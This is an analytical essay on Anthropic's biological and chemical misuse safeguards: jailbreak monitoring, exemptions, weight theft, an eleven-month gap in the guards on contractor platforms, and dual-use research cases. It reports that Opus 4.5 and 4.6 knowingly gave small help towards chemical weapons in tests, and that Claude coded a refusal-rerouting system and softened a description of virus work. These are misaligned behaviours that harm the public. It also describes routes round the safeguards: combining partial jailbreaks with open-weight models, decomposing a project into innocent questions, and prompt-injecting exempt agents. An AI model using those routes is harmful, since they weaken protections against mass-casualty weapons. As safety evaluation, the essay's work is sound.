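Anthropic once planned to rely more heavily on looking for misuse after it had happened. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of protection:

- access controls suited to each group of users;
- real-time guards;
- slower classifiers that would examine the model's answers more thoroughly afterwards;
- a process for detecting and repairing jailbreaks.

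The slower classifiers were supposed to alert the repair team to new jailbreaks. If the team couldn't repair one immediately, it would change the model's instructions to reinforce the safety rules in the meantime.

In the May 2025 report, Anthropic kept this offline monitoring as a way to detect jailbreaks people were actually using. It also planned to run the monitors on its bug bounty, where it would know which attacks had succeeded and could see how many the monitors caught. But by February 2026, Anthropic was giving offline monitoring less weight.

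Anthropic then learned about new jailbreaks mainly through reports from bounty participants and other red-teamers, and through outside firms. The firms searched public forums and the dark web for jailbreaks and for leaked API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. These sources worked best when someone shared, sold or reported a jailbreak. A person who found one alone and used it secretly gave them very little to detect, except perhaps failed attempts that set off the guards.

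The outside firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces by February 2026. Anthropic admits it can't tell whether none existed there or the firms had failed to get into the places where people might trade them.

The company has since taken steps towards looking for patterns over time again. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the August report by the security blog rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect harmful projects whose individual requests look innocent. Anthropic has already caught several attacks that used a customer's compromised account or key against that customer, which it could do only by examining many requests together.

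Keeping data for 30 days would help against a threat that takes months, but Anthropic would have only a sixth of the record of a six-month project at any one time. Reviewers would have to recognise the project from that part, or keep records from suspicious accounts for longer. Some customers chose Anthropic's service because it would not retain their data, and according to rud.is, highly regulated organisations may leave.

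Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) also sets a goal of building a system by January 1, 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement. The system will focus on cyberattacks at first, so any help against biological misuse will probably come later.

### Private and purchased jailbreaks

A private jailbreak can last much longer than a public one because Anthropic may not know about it. It keeps working at least until someone else finds and reports the same weakness, or Anthropic happens to fix it while repairing something else.

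In 2025 Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find an effective universal jailbreak well before any bounty participant, red-teamer or person who posts jailbreaks online. In February 2026 it called this scenario "plausible", though still less likely than a public jailbreak. It pointed out that even extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, and that most seemed to make the model's answers significantly worse.

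The number of jailbreaks found depends on who is looking. Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He praises the institute but doubts that it is near the limit of what a skilled team could find.

A later result raises more doubt about how hard jailbreaks are to find. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared its results with those from the bounties the company ran between April 20 and September 11. The system attacked three generations of biology guards, using the same eight questions as the human participants. It beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and guard, and matched it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

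Anthropic had used the small number of successful bounty entries as evidence that jailbreaks were hard to find. The new result suggests that they were hard to find by hand. If attackers can build or obtain a similar tool, someone with little skill at jailbreaking might find one in only a couple of days.

But the comparison was made question by question, so it doesn't show that the system found a single method that worked on all eight. Anthropic could also attack its own safeguards without limit, while an outsider's account might attract attention. And the company can use the system to find and repair weaknesses before outsiders find them, which strengthens another part of its argument. Whether automated attacks improve the safeguards overall depends on whether Anthropic's tools stay better than the attackers'.

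Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker who can't find a jailbreak would buy one. For that to happen, someone would have to find the jailbreak well before the bounty participants did and sell it only to people who would not reveal it. The attacker would have to be one of those buyers and risk detection during the purchase.

A chain of conditions like this can make an event look less likely than it is, because some of them tend to occur together. A seller has a strong reason to choose discreet customers, since the jailbreak loses its value once Anthropic repairs the weakness. Selling it to several buyers could also earn more than a single bounty payment. But a seller who wants several customers has to advertise, and one of the buyers might work for a firm that Anthropic has hired.

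### People the guards do not check

Some people don't need a jailbreak because Anthropic has exempted them from the guards. Biologists at a vaccine company, for example, may need answers that the guards would block. An attacker with access to an exempt account would have the model's full ability for as long as that access lasted, without waiting for a gap in the guards.

Anthropic vets organisations by hand before it grants exemptions. It looks at whether they are legitimate, whether they follow its policies and how well they protect their systems. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic described three groups:

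- One major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions.
- A few hundred other users had exemptions.
- Claude Gov, a version for the US government, was available without the guards on secret and top-secret networks, with no fixed limit on the number of authorised users.

Anthropic notes that millions of people hold US security clearances, so the third group could become very large. Its members must pass government vetting and work on isolated networks from approved locations, which should deter most misuse. The life sciences company's employees have expertise and probably access to laboratories, so most are not the novices the guards are mainly meant to stop. An exemption might matter more to a malicious expert, or to an outsider who steals an employee's key.

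Anthropic tightened the exemption process in November 2025. In large organisations, it began to exempt only the individual employees who could show they needed it. It also began to consider whether an organisation's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

Even so, Anthropic's assessment of this route changed from "unlikely" in 2025 to "unlikely, though not implausible" in February 2026, and it expected to grant more exemptions over time. It can reduce the demand for exemptions by making the guards more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how it later retrained the guards on Fable 5 to block far fewer harmless requests.

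An attacker might also hijack an exempt user's AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent may read and follow instead of its user's. According to rud.is, Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. Criminals already have a financial reason to hijack agents, since they could run ordinary tasks on them for free, but no significant operation of that kind is known to have succeeded.

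That is useful evidence that large-scale hijacking is hard, which matters for a thief who needs many agents to get free computing. It is less convincing evidence that a single targeted attack is hard, because an attacker who wants a weapon might need only one agent.

People have already stolen access to an unguarded model. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the key gave them access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology guards. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Its staff reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

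The repair took 90 minutes, but the access had lasted for weeks because nobody at Anthropic knew about it. A faster repair would barely have shortened that time. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outsider, although it had said it was monitoring for leaked keys.

### Stolen weights

Repairs offer almost no protection once someone has stolen a model's weights, because Anthropic can't update the safeguards on a copy that runs on someone else's computers. The company relies on preventing theft to address this risk.

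In 2025 Anthropic believed that stealing the weights would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers". By February 2026 it had shortened this to "the majority of attackers", which may be only a change of wording. It excluded sophisticated insiders and attackers backed by a state. Before May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. That month, when it released Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

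The August 2026 report described the security measures as a defence against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The measures include limits on how much data can leave Anthropic's systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could reliably stop the most capable state attackers. It also expects the incentive to steal the weights to grow as it closes other routes to its models.

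A novice with a basic science degree is unlikely to be able to steal a model from a well-defended company, and a state that could do so probably has weapons experts already. The greater worry is that a capable thief could pass the model on to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it would expect to find out about a widely available copy and act to shut it down. Anthropic may be underestimating how quickly people can copy a file. Once a model has spread to many computers, taking down the original source does little to stop its use. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from the model's training data, but it thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect with further training.

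### Eleven months without the guards

In the largest known failure, the biology guards did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the guards, until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers, which helps Anthropic train and test the models. Anthropic disclosed the gap, which didn't involve a jailbreak or a theft, in its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026.

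According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. These people numbered nearly five times the commercial users Anthropic had knowingly agreed to exempt by February 2026. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside companies had vetted them, and Anthropic admitted that many of these companies "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the novices the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic thought one of the companies could probably have hired such a person, for example as a red-teamer.

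The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged content. Anthropic therefore had no record of the exchanges the guards would have flagged, and had to search past transcripts for them.

Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to examine everything the users had written during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

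Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The review is decent evidence for this, since it covered all the users' messages and turned up few suspicious conversations. Most contractors were presumably there to earn money, and very few people want to build a biological weapon.

The review was weakest for red-teaming transcripts, where Anthropic thought an attacker might have been. Someone hired as a red-teamer could have asked dangerous questions as part of the job. Staff read a random sample of only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had come from a real attacker, the sample would have had about an 8% chance of including it. Even then, the reader might not have noticed, because the attacker's questions would have looked like any other red-teamer's.

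Anthropic also found it reassuring that most of the conversations were short, because it expects an attacker to need help for weeks. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each, far more than the dozens of queries in its threat model. A person could have spread a long project over many short conversations, so the length of each one is weak evidence of how much help that person received in total.

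In 2025 Anthropic had said that if its output guards stopped working and the model answered harmful questions as a result, it would treat the period as similar to one in which a universal jailbreak was available, "although worse". It expected this to be rare. For the contractors, the guards were off for about eleven months without a break, long enough for the kind of project that Anthropic worries about. The forecast of one day in five or ten covered only jailbreaks available to the public. It left out a large group of people with better access than any jailbreak would have given them, so the gap doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

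### The corrected risk rating

In February 2026, with the contractor gap still open, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models' help with known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It believed the same would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. In August it raised the February rating to low, explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". According to Mowshowitz, it also rated the current risk as low but not negligible.

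The change is hard to interpret because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's ratings have no strict definitions, so the difference between "very low" and "low" is largely a matter of judgment. It matters more that Anthropic admitted it had missed something important. The company said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and Mowshowitz thinks it was right to make this its main worry.

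The February report had also concluded that Anthropic met its own recommendation for the industry, which covers misuse of a developer's products and theft of its model weights. Access through a contractor platform is arguably neither, so the gap may not contradict the exact wording. But the gap gave tens of thousands of people the unguarded access that the recommendation was supposed to prevent.

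If someone told Mowshowitz they had got past the safeguards, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than used a jailbreak. Both failures on the contractor platforms fit this description. A bug bounty can't find such problems because its participants attack a model with its safeguards switched on.

By February 2026 Anthropic was regularly sending identical prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms to check that the guards blocked the same content on each. The same test on the contractor platforms would have shown within minutes that nothing was being blocked.

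Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, has had the power to request an outside review of the Risk Reports, but it had not requested one for the August report. An outside reviewer might not have found the contractor gap, but might have asked for a list of everyone who could reach the models and asked how Anthropic knew that the guards were running for each of them.

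## What the safeguards were not required to stop

Contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms could get help that the safeguards should have withheld. Anthropic never required the safeguards to stop some other kinds of misuse. When it launched Opus 4, it said the safeguards did not aim to stop people from getting single facts that anyone can look up, using jailbreaks that are not universal, or causing harm unrelated to CBRN weapons. At first, they also covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did consider the risk that people could get dangerous help by combining answers to innocent-looking questions, but it has published little evidence that its safeguards prevent this.

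### Single facts that anyone can look up

Anthropic expects that building a weapon would take a long project with repeated help, so it inferred that its safeguards didn't need to stop a user from getting a single commonly available fact. Someone who learns a nerve agent's formula from a model could have found it in a reference book, and still has nearly all the work of making the weapon left to do.

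Blocking common facts would also affect many people with ordinary reasons to ask. Anthropic found this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. After Anthropic rewrote the rules in August 2026, the number of diverted questions fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic expected the change to help people who wanted to understand their symptoms, interpret laboratory results or study biology.

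The case for not blocking common facts is weaker when a fact is public but hard to recognise as correct. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a capable model could guide people to the reliable parts. A novice who finds five conflicting answers online may gain a lot from a model that picks the right one.

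A rare fact could matter more than any number of common ones if it removes a bottleneck. In his review of the August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz objects to the argument that, because the models have poor strategic judgment, a single interaction is unlikely to help much. An attacker might have a workable strategy but lack one piece of specific knowledge.

Anthropic's first exclusion covers only commonly available information, so the safeguards should still block a rare fact. But if someone extracts that fact with a jailbreak that works once, the second exclusion applies, and the standard doesn't require the safeguards to prevent it. Although each exclusion looks reasonable by itself, together they leave a gap where a single answer could be most useful.

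An April 2026 trial gives some idea of how often one answer would be enough. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons experience, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure in 16 hours. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve participants used Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards, and their protocols had 4.3 critical failures on average, with two in the best protocol.

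So even trained biologists using a very capable model needed more than one further fact to complete a protocol, which supports Anthropic's choice. But the gap isn't large, and it may be shrinking. Participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, although an earlier group with Opus 4.5 and an extra day averaged 5.6.

Anthropic could test the exclusion by giving people with only internet access the answers to two or three questions that experts consider bottlenecks. If their plans improved nearly as much as those of people with full access to a model, single answers would deserve much stronger protection.

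### Jailbreaks that answer only some questions

Anthropic is less concerned about jailbreaks that work briefly or make the model's answers worse, because someone relying on them would struggle to get useful guidance throughout a long project. It applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks that work on only some questions, though an attacker could use more than one.

Suppose a project depends on ten questions, and each jailbreak answers a random half of them. With m jailbreaks, the chance of answering any one question is 1 − 0.5^m, and the chance of answering all ten is (1 − 0.5^m)^10. The attacker's chance is much higher if other sources already answer six of the questions, because the jailbreaks then have to answer only four.

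| Jailbreaks combined | Chance of covering all ten questions | Chance of covering the remaining four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 32% |
| 3 | 26% | 59% |
| 4 | 52% | 77% |

These figures are too favourable to the attacker if different jailbreaks fail on the same questions, and Anthropic's first bug bounty suggests that they often do. In that bounty, the best single report got fully detailed answers to five of the ten questions, and pooling each participant's reports raised the best result only to six. However, two people completed the 2025 public challenge with several separate jailbreaks.

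The questions an attacker can't answer from other sources may also be the hardest to get past the classifier guards. Anthropic trains the guards on the most dangerous content, which people are also least likely to publish. An attacker who fills the easy gaps from the internet or from a knowledgeable acquaintance could be left with the questions on which every jailbreak fails.

Anthropic's bug bounty also rewards partial jailbreaks, so the company learns about many of them and can fix the weaknesses they exploit. It may already have the data to test whether they are as harmless as it assumes. It could combine all the partial jailbreaks participants reported in a month and check whether together they answered all eight questions in full detail. If they regularly did, an attacker who can collect several partial jailbreaks would have little need for a universal one.

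### What other models will answer

An attacker can also fill the gaps with another AI model, and in 2026 some capable models had almost no safeguards. The main concern is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how SaferAI, a safety non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On biology and hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a few months. It refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. This suggests that a user could get much of the science relevant to a bioweapon without a jailbreak. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would answer a plain request for help with a weapon, because dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes.

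The gap in general ability is similar. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by four months.

Refusal rates vary much more between models than ability does. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models from ten major developers. On the prompts that models should decline, refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points. The sample includes models from as far back as 2022, so some of the models that refused least may be too old to be much help.

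Even an open-weight model that reliably refuses harmful requests offers limited protection. Z.ai can safeguard the version it hosts, but someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can remove the safeguards. Teran also judges in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that safeguards on open models are unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse.

A model only a few months behind Opus 4.7 is probably at least as capable in biology as Opus 4 was. If so, by August 2026 anyone with suitable hardware could get roughly the ability that Anthropic began guarding fifteen months earlier. Safeguards on one company's model delay access to that level of help, perhaps by a year or so, but can't prevent it permanently.

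Anthropic gains little by tightening its safeguards against questions that an open model will answer anyway, so partial jailbreaks that unlock only those questions matter less. But an attacker who uses an open model for most of the project needs Claude only for the few questions that the open model gets wrong. A jailbreak that covers just those few would be enough, even if it falls far short of universal.

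Specialised tools, which are models trained on proteins or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, add to the problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which assessed 57 of these tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Such tools have usually required expertise, but GovAI argues that general-purpose agents could let novices use them and help more people remove their safeguards or retrain them on data that the developers left out for safety reasons.

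Rivals can also copy some of a guarded model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. The new model might have the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. The radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic had found one such campaign against its most capable models and described it as covert and "industrial-scale". Safeguards on biology questions may keep the most dangerous answers out of the copied material, but they do little to stop rivals from copying the general scientific skill that makes those answers possible.

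To measure how much its safeguards achieve, Anthropic would have to test people who can also use all the other available resources. One group could have the internet and the best open-weight model, and a second could have those plus a safeguarded Claude and several partial jailbreaks. If the second group did much better, that would show that partial jailbreaks deserve more attention. If both groups did well, the main weakness would lie outside Anthropic's products.

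### Innocent questions that add up

A user might get help with a weapon by asking about general methods or harmless organisms and applying the answers. In 2025, Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had designed its classifiers to block attempts to get harmful help through benign questions. In February 2026, it made the weaker and probably more realistic claim that the design would "limit the effectiveness of these tactics".

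Neither document reports a test of what someone could assemble from a long series of permitted answers. The nearest public evidence is that the Opus 4 guards blocked about two-thirds of the questions in WMDP and nearly three-quarters of those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Neither set contains the most hazardous questions, so the guards block far more than openly forbidden requests. But both sets consist of separate questions, so the results don't measure how much the permitted answers would help when combined.

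SecureBio's test doesn't settle this either. SecureBio thinks models should always answer the test's 144 prompts about harmless biology, including some close to risky topics. That rule is sensible for each prompt on its own, but a model that follows it perfectly could still give a patient user many useful pieces of information.

The best reason to expect unskilled attackers to fail is that breaking a weapons project into harmless questions takes skill. A person has to know which principles matter and how to apply the answers to the real task, and a novice needs help because they don't know these things. They also can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. According to Anthropic, chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, found that it presented sourced, estimated and invented figures with equal confidence. Someone who combines dozens of such answers could compound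 the errors.

An unguarded model might provide some of the missing judgment, so this argument also weakens as open-weight models improve. A trained scientist could do much of the work alone.

Safeguards that check one exchange at a time are poorly suited to this threat. Anthropic can respond by blocking more of the surrounding subject, as it did with Fable 5, or by looking at a user's requests over time. Broader blocking turns away many innocent people, and every harmless topic that Anthropic reopens gives a careful attacker a little more useful information. When Anthropic relaxed the Fable 5 rules, it checked that the safeguards would still generally block harmful questions and dual-use research. Its planned 30-day record of conversations is better suited to the threat, because a pattern of requests can be suspicious even if no single request is.

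Anthropic could get the missing evidence from a fairly simple experiment. In the planning trials that Anthropic has described, people used a model without safeguards or one with a working jailbreak. It could add a group that used the safeguarded model without a jailbreak. If this group wrote much better weapons plans than people with only the internet, the model's permitted answers would together be providing help that the safeguards are meant to block.

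### Weapons other than biological ones

Anthropic prioritised biological weapons mainly because a virus can spread far beyond its initial target, while most other weapons have local effects. It also thinks cheaper genetic synthesis and standardised laboratory kits have lowered some of the practical barriers that used to protect the public.

Anthropic's tests use a much higher threshold of harm for biological weapons than for chemical ones. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biology experts to consider events significantly worse than COVID-19, and chemistry experts to consider attacks with more than 3,000 casualties, worse than any known terrorist attack. Its February Risk Report cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. Using the lower figure, it would take more than 2,300 chemical attacks at Anthropic's threshold to do as much harm as one such pandemic.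 The comparison is crude because casualties include the injured, but it is a strong reason to deal with biology first. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's reasoning, agrees that chemical attacks are a much smaller threat.

It is less clear that scale justified leaving chemical weapons out of the guards altogether. The 2025 threshold referred to CBRN weapons in general, and Anthropic did not limit it to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage until 2026. Defenders were also expected to notice a series of chemical attacks, but that would not protect the victims of the first one.

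Anthropic already had a method for guarding against chemical weapons. It had built an experimental guard and invited the public to attack it three months before Opus 4 came out. It therefore probably left chemical weapons out because they were a lower priority, or because a second guard would have cost more and blocked more legitimate questions.

Models may now help more with chemistry than with biology. Expert testers rated Mythos 5's help with chemical weapons as close to a specialist's, higher than the typical rating for biology. In a separate exercise, the model gave PhD chemists moderate help, and their plans looked plausible on paper. But Anthropic reports that the plans were still held back by problems with physics and large-scale production that the model could not solve. Much of the case for treating chemical weapons as a smaller threat depends on these bottlenecks, so a model that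 overcame them would weaken that case considerably.

Anthropic has since widened its coverage. By April 2026 it was monitoring for chemical risks and blocking "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content". In June it described the ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent frontier models as covering chemical and biological misuse, and it gave Fable 5 further classifiers for chemistry and biology. The "non-dual-use" limit still excludes a good deal, because many dangerous chemicals have industrial uses.

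Where the safeguards don't apply, Anthropic depends more on the model's own refusals, which have sometimes failed. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer. These failures show why a safeguard separate from the model's refusals is useful.

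Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold in 2026, although it says it is working with the US Department of Energy to make sure it understands the nuclear risks. Materials are the main obstacle to making these weapons, so evidence that models help people obtain or produce those materials would undermine the decision.

Anthropic also assumes that attackers will pursue the kinds of weapon its safeguards cover. It says its refusal rules are "quite broad" on the relevant topics but admits that protection is weaker against unexpected approaches. Mowshowitz is generally wary of safety arguments that depend on a list of known threats, but he is more open to one here because making a weapon may involve a limited number of routes and bottlenecks that experts can list.

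### Harm outside CBRN

The ASL-3 standard came from a policy about catastrophic risk, so it left fraud, hacking, propaganda and most other crimes to Anthropic's ordinary safeguards. Yet these crimes make up much of the misuse the company finds. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes notable cases from the previous nine months in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Only biological misuse falls within the subject area of the original ASL-3 safeguards.

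The number of cases is a poor guide to where the strongest safeguards belong, though a critic could object that Anthropic built its strongest protection against a disaster that may never happen while people were already suffering from other kinds of misuse. A company can learn from a hundred scams, ban the accounts and improve its detection, but a pandemic would do too much harm for it to rely on learning afterwards. Ordinary safeguards are therefore a reasonable choice for frequent, limited harms, provided the company notices them early.

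Hacking is the hardest case, since one attack on important infrastructure could do enormous damage. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August Risk Report still leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. The classifiers Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June had already gone further than its catastrophic-risk analysis, covering hacking, distillation and work that would speed up frontier AI development. When one detects such a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead.

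For harms outside the scope of the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic relies on its Usage Policy, training its models to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring for misuse. When customers fine-tune a model on their own data, filters also check for harmful material. Users can report dangerous answers. These measures cover far more subjects than the ASL-3 safeguards but are easier to get around, and monitoring often catches misuse only after it has begun.

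The September report covers operations that Anthropic found and disrupted, so it can't show how many the company missed. The exclusion would look wrong if investigators traced a catastrophe outside CBRN to help from a model, or if Anthropic kept discovering serious operations only after they had done most of their damage.

| Left out or weakly covered | Anthropic's reason | Main objection | Remaining protection | Evidence against the choice |
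|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common single facts | They add little to what is public, and a project needs much more | A model can pick the right answer from many wrong ones, and one rare fact may remove a bottleneck | Refusals, and guards that often block these facts anyway | A few answers improve novices' plans almost as much as full access |
| Partial jailbreaks | They give unreliable help over a long project | Attackers can combine them and fill gaps with the internet or open-weight models | Guards on every exchange, rewards for reports, and repairs | Pooled partial jailbreaks regularly answer every test question in full |
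| Innocent-looking questions | The design of the guards limits what people can gain this way | No published test shows how well this works | Broad blocking in biology, and planned checks over time | Novices with a guarded model plan far better than those with only the internet |
| Weapons other than biological ones | Chemical attacks rarely reach the same scale, and materials limit nuclear and radiological weapons | Smaller attacks can still kill many people, and models give strong help with chemistry | Refusals, monitoring and, by April 2026, guards on some chemical content | Models solve the problems of large-scale production or of obtaining materials |
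| Harm outside CBRN | Most of it is limited in scale, and other policies cover it | Much of the known misuse happens here, and a cyberattack could be catastrophic | Refusals, usage rules, monitoring and, on Fable 5, guards against hacking | A catastrophe outside CBRN, or repeated late discovery of serious misuse |

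## Skilled scientists and dual-use research

Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards to stop someone with a basic science education from recreating a known weapon, and its arguments about long projects, universal jailbreaks and quick repairs all assume this kind of user. Unlike a novice, a trained biologist already knows which innocent-looking questions to ask to get help. In 2026 Anthropic's models became useful to experts too, and the company found working scientists using Claude for dual-use research, whose results could serve either medicine or weapons.

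### How an expert differs from a novice

Anthropic expects "non-experts" to need guidance through a long project, but this may not apply to someone who has worked in a laboratory for years. An expert can follow a procedure, recognise a failed experiment and work out what went wrong. They may want help with only one design problem or difficult analysis, so a jailbreak that works for an afternoon might be enough, even if it makes the answers worse.

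An expert often needs no jailbreak, because the same request makes sense as medical research. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Safeguards that blocked every such request would also block a good deal of medical research.

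Asking users about their purpose doesn't solve this. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, argues that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, since a sophisticated attacker will hide their intent. Some scientists may also answer every question honestly and still be helping to build a weapon, because they don't know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

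Starting with novices is still defensible because there are so many more of them. Suppose 1,000 untrained people try to make a weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and ten expert teams try with a 10% chance each. Each group would produce one success on average. A model that doubled everyone's chances would add one success in each group, so the experts would matter as much as the novices. With 10,000 novices, or only one expert team, the novices would matter ten times as much.

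Nobody knows exactly how much AI models could help skilled scientists do dangerous biology, but Anthropic had some evidence about its own models in 2025. According to the threat report, tests clearly showed that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with such work. If a model barely helps experts, it makes sense to aim the safeguards at novices. But the assumption that models barely help experts was based on a particular generation of models, and Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about current ones.

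### Five cases from the September report

The threat report describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. All the users got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its models.

| Case | Research | Who used Claude | What the guards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a naturally circulating virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Virologists, through a platform that served dozens of life scientists | Blocked the requests that led to the investigation |
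| 2 | Adapting a dangerous animal virus to mammals | One researcher at a credible institution | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| 3 | Studying how a family of viruses disables immune defences | One customer of a reseller with more than a dozen | Allowed it |
| 4 | Designing new molecules based on venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Largely allowed it |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins by computer | A researcher in a national public programme | Largely allowed it |

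The first case began in May 2026, when a guard blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants suggested that civilians would do the research, but planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic found this combination worrying enough to investigate, even though the guards had blocked every related exchange. It discovered a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The platform's operator saw academics as customers who disliked the guards, and had built a system that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse.

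Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Claude then wrote much of the code for a new version of the rerouting system, because the operator described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the written results, which made the changes to the virus sound less dangerous by describing them as losses of function.

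The safeguards worked in the first case, and the project continued without the answers they had blocked. Anthropic could stop its own model from helping with the most sensitive questions, but it could not control the laboratory or the other company's model.

The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic had expected such long, persistent use from a novice, but this user was a working scientist. The research was at an early stage, though the data suggested that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. All the exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that they mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

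Anthropic counts this as a success because the safeguards on its more capable models pushed the researcher towards weaker ones. That is fair if the weaker models give little help. Anthropic had made the same assumption in February, when it left its less capable models without the ASL-3 safeguards.

In the third case, a customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to write a complete grant application in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses, statistical plan and contingency plan. The application described access to a high-containment laboratory and plans to work with live viruses. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the safeguards didn't block it. But knowing which genes help a virus resist the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen that resistance.

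A skilled user got a substantial piece of research planning in one hour, though a grant application is far from a weapon and most of the scientific work remained. Someone who already has a laboratory and trained staff may not need months of advice from a model.

The guards largely did not react to the venom and toxin projects because Anthropic had built them to keep known, potentially catastrophic weapons out of the reach of novices. These users were experts studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. In the fourth case, the stated goals included painkillers and antidepressants, but the researcher's collection included molecules that cause paralysis. In the fifth, the researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague. This secrecy looks suspicious, though scientists can also have ordinary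 reasons for it, such as an unpublished discovery.

Anthropic could not determine what any of these people intended, and it writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying working scientists could put them in danger.

### How far five cases can take the argument

Anthropic chose these cases because they were among the most notable and novel it had found, so they don't show how common such research is. A search of 30 days of use associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions gives a better idea. Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

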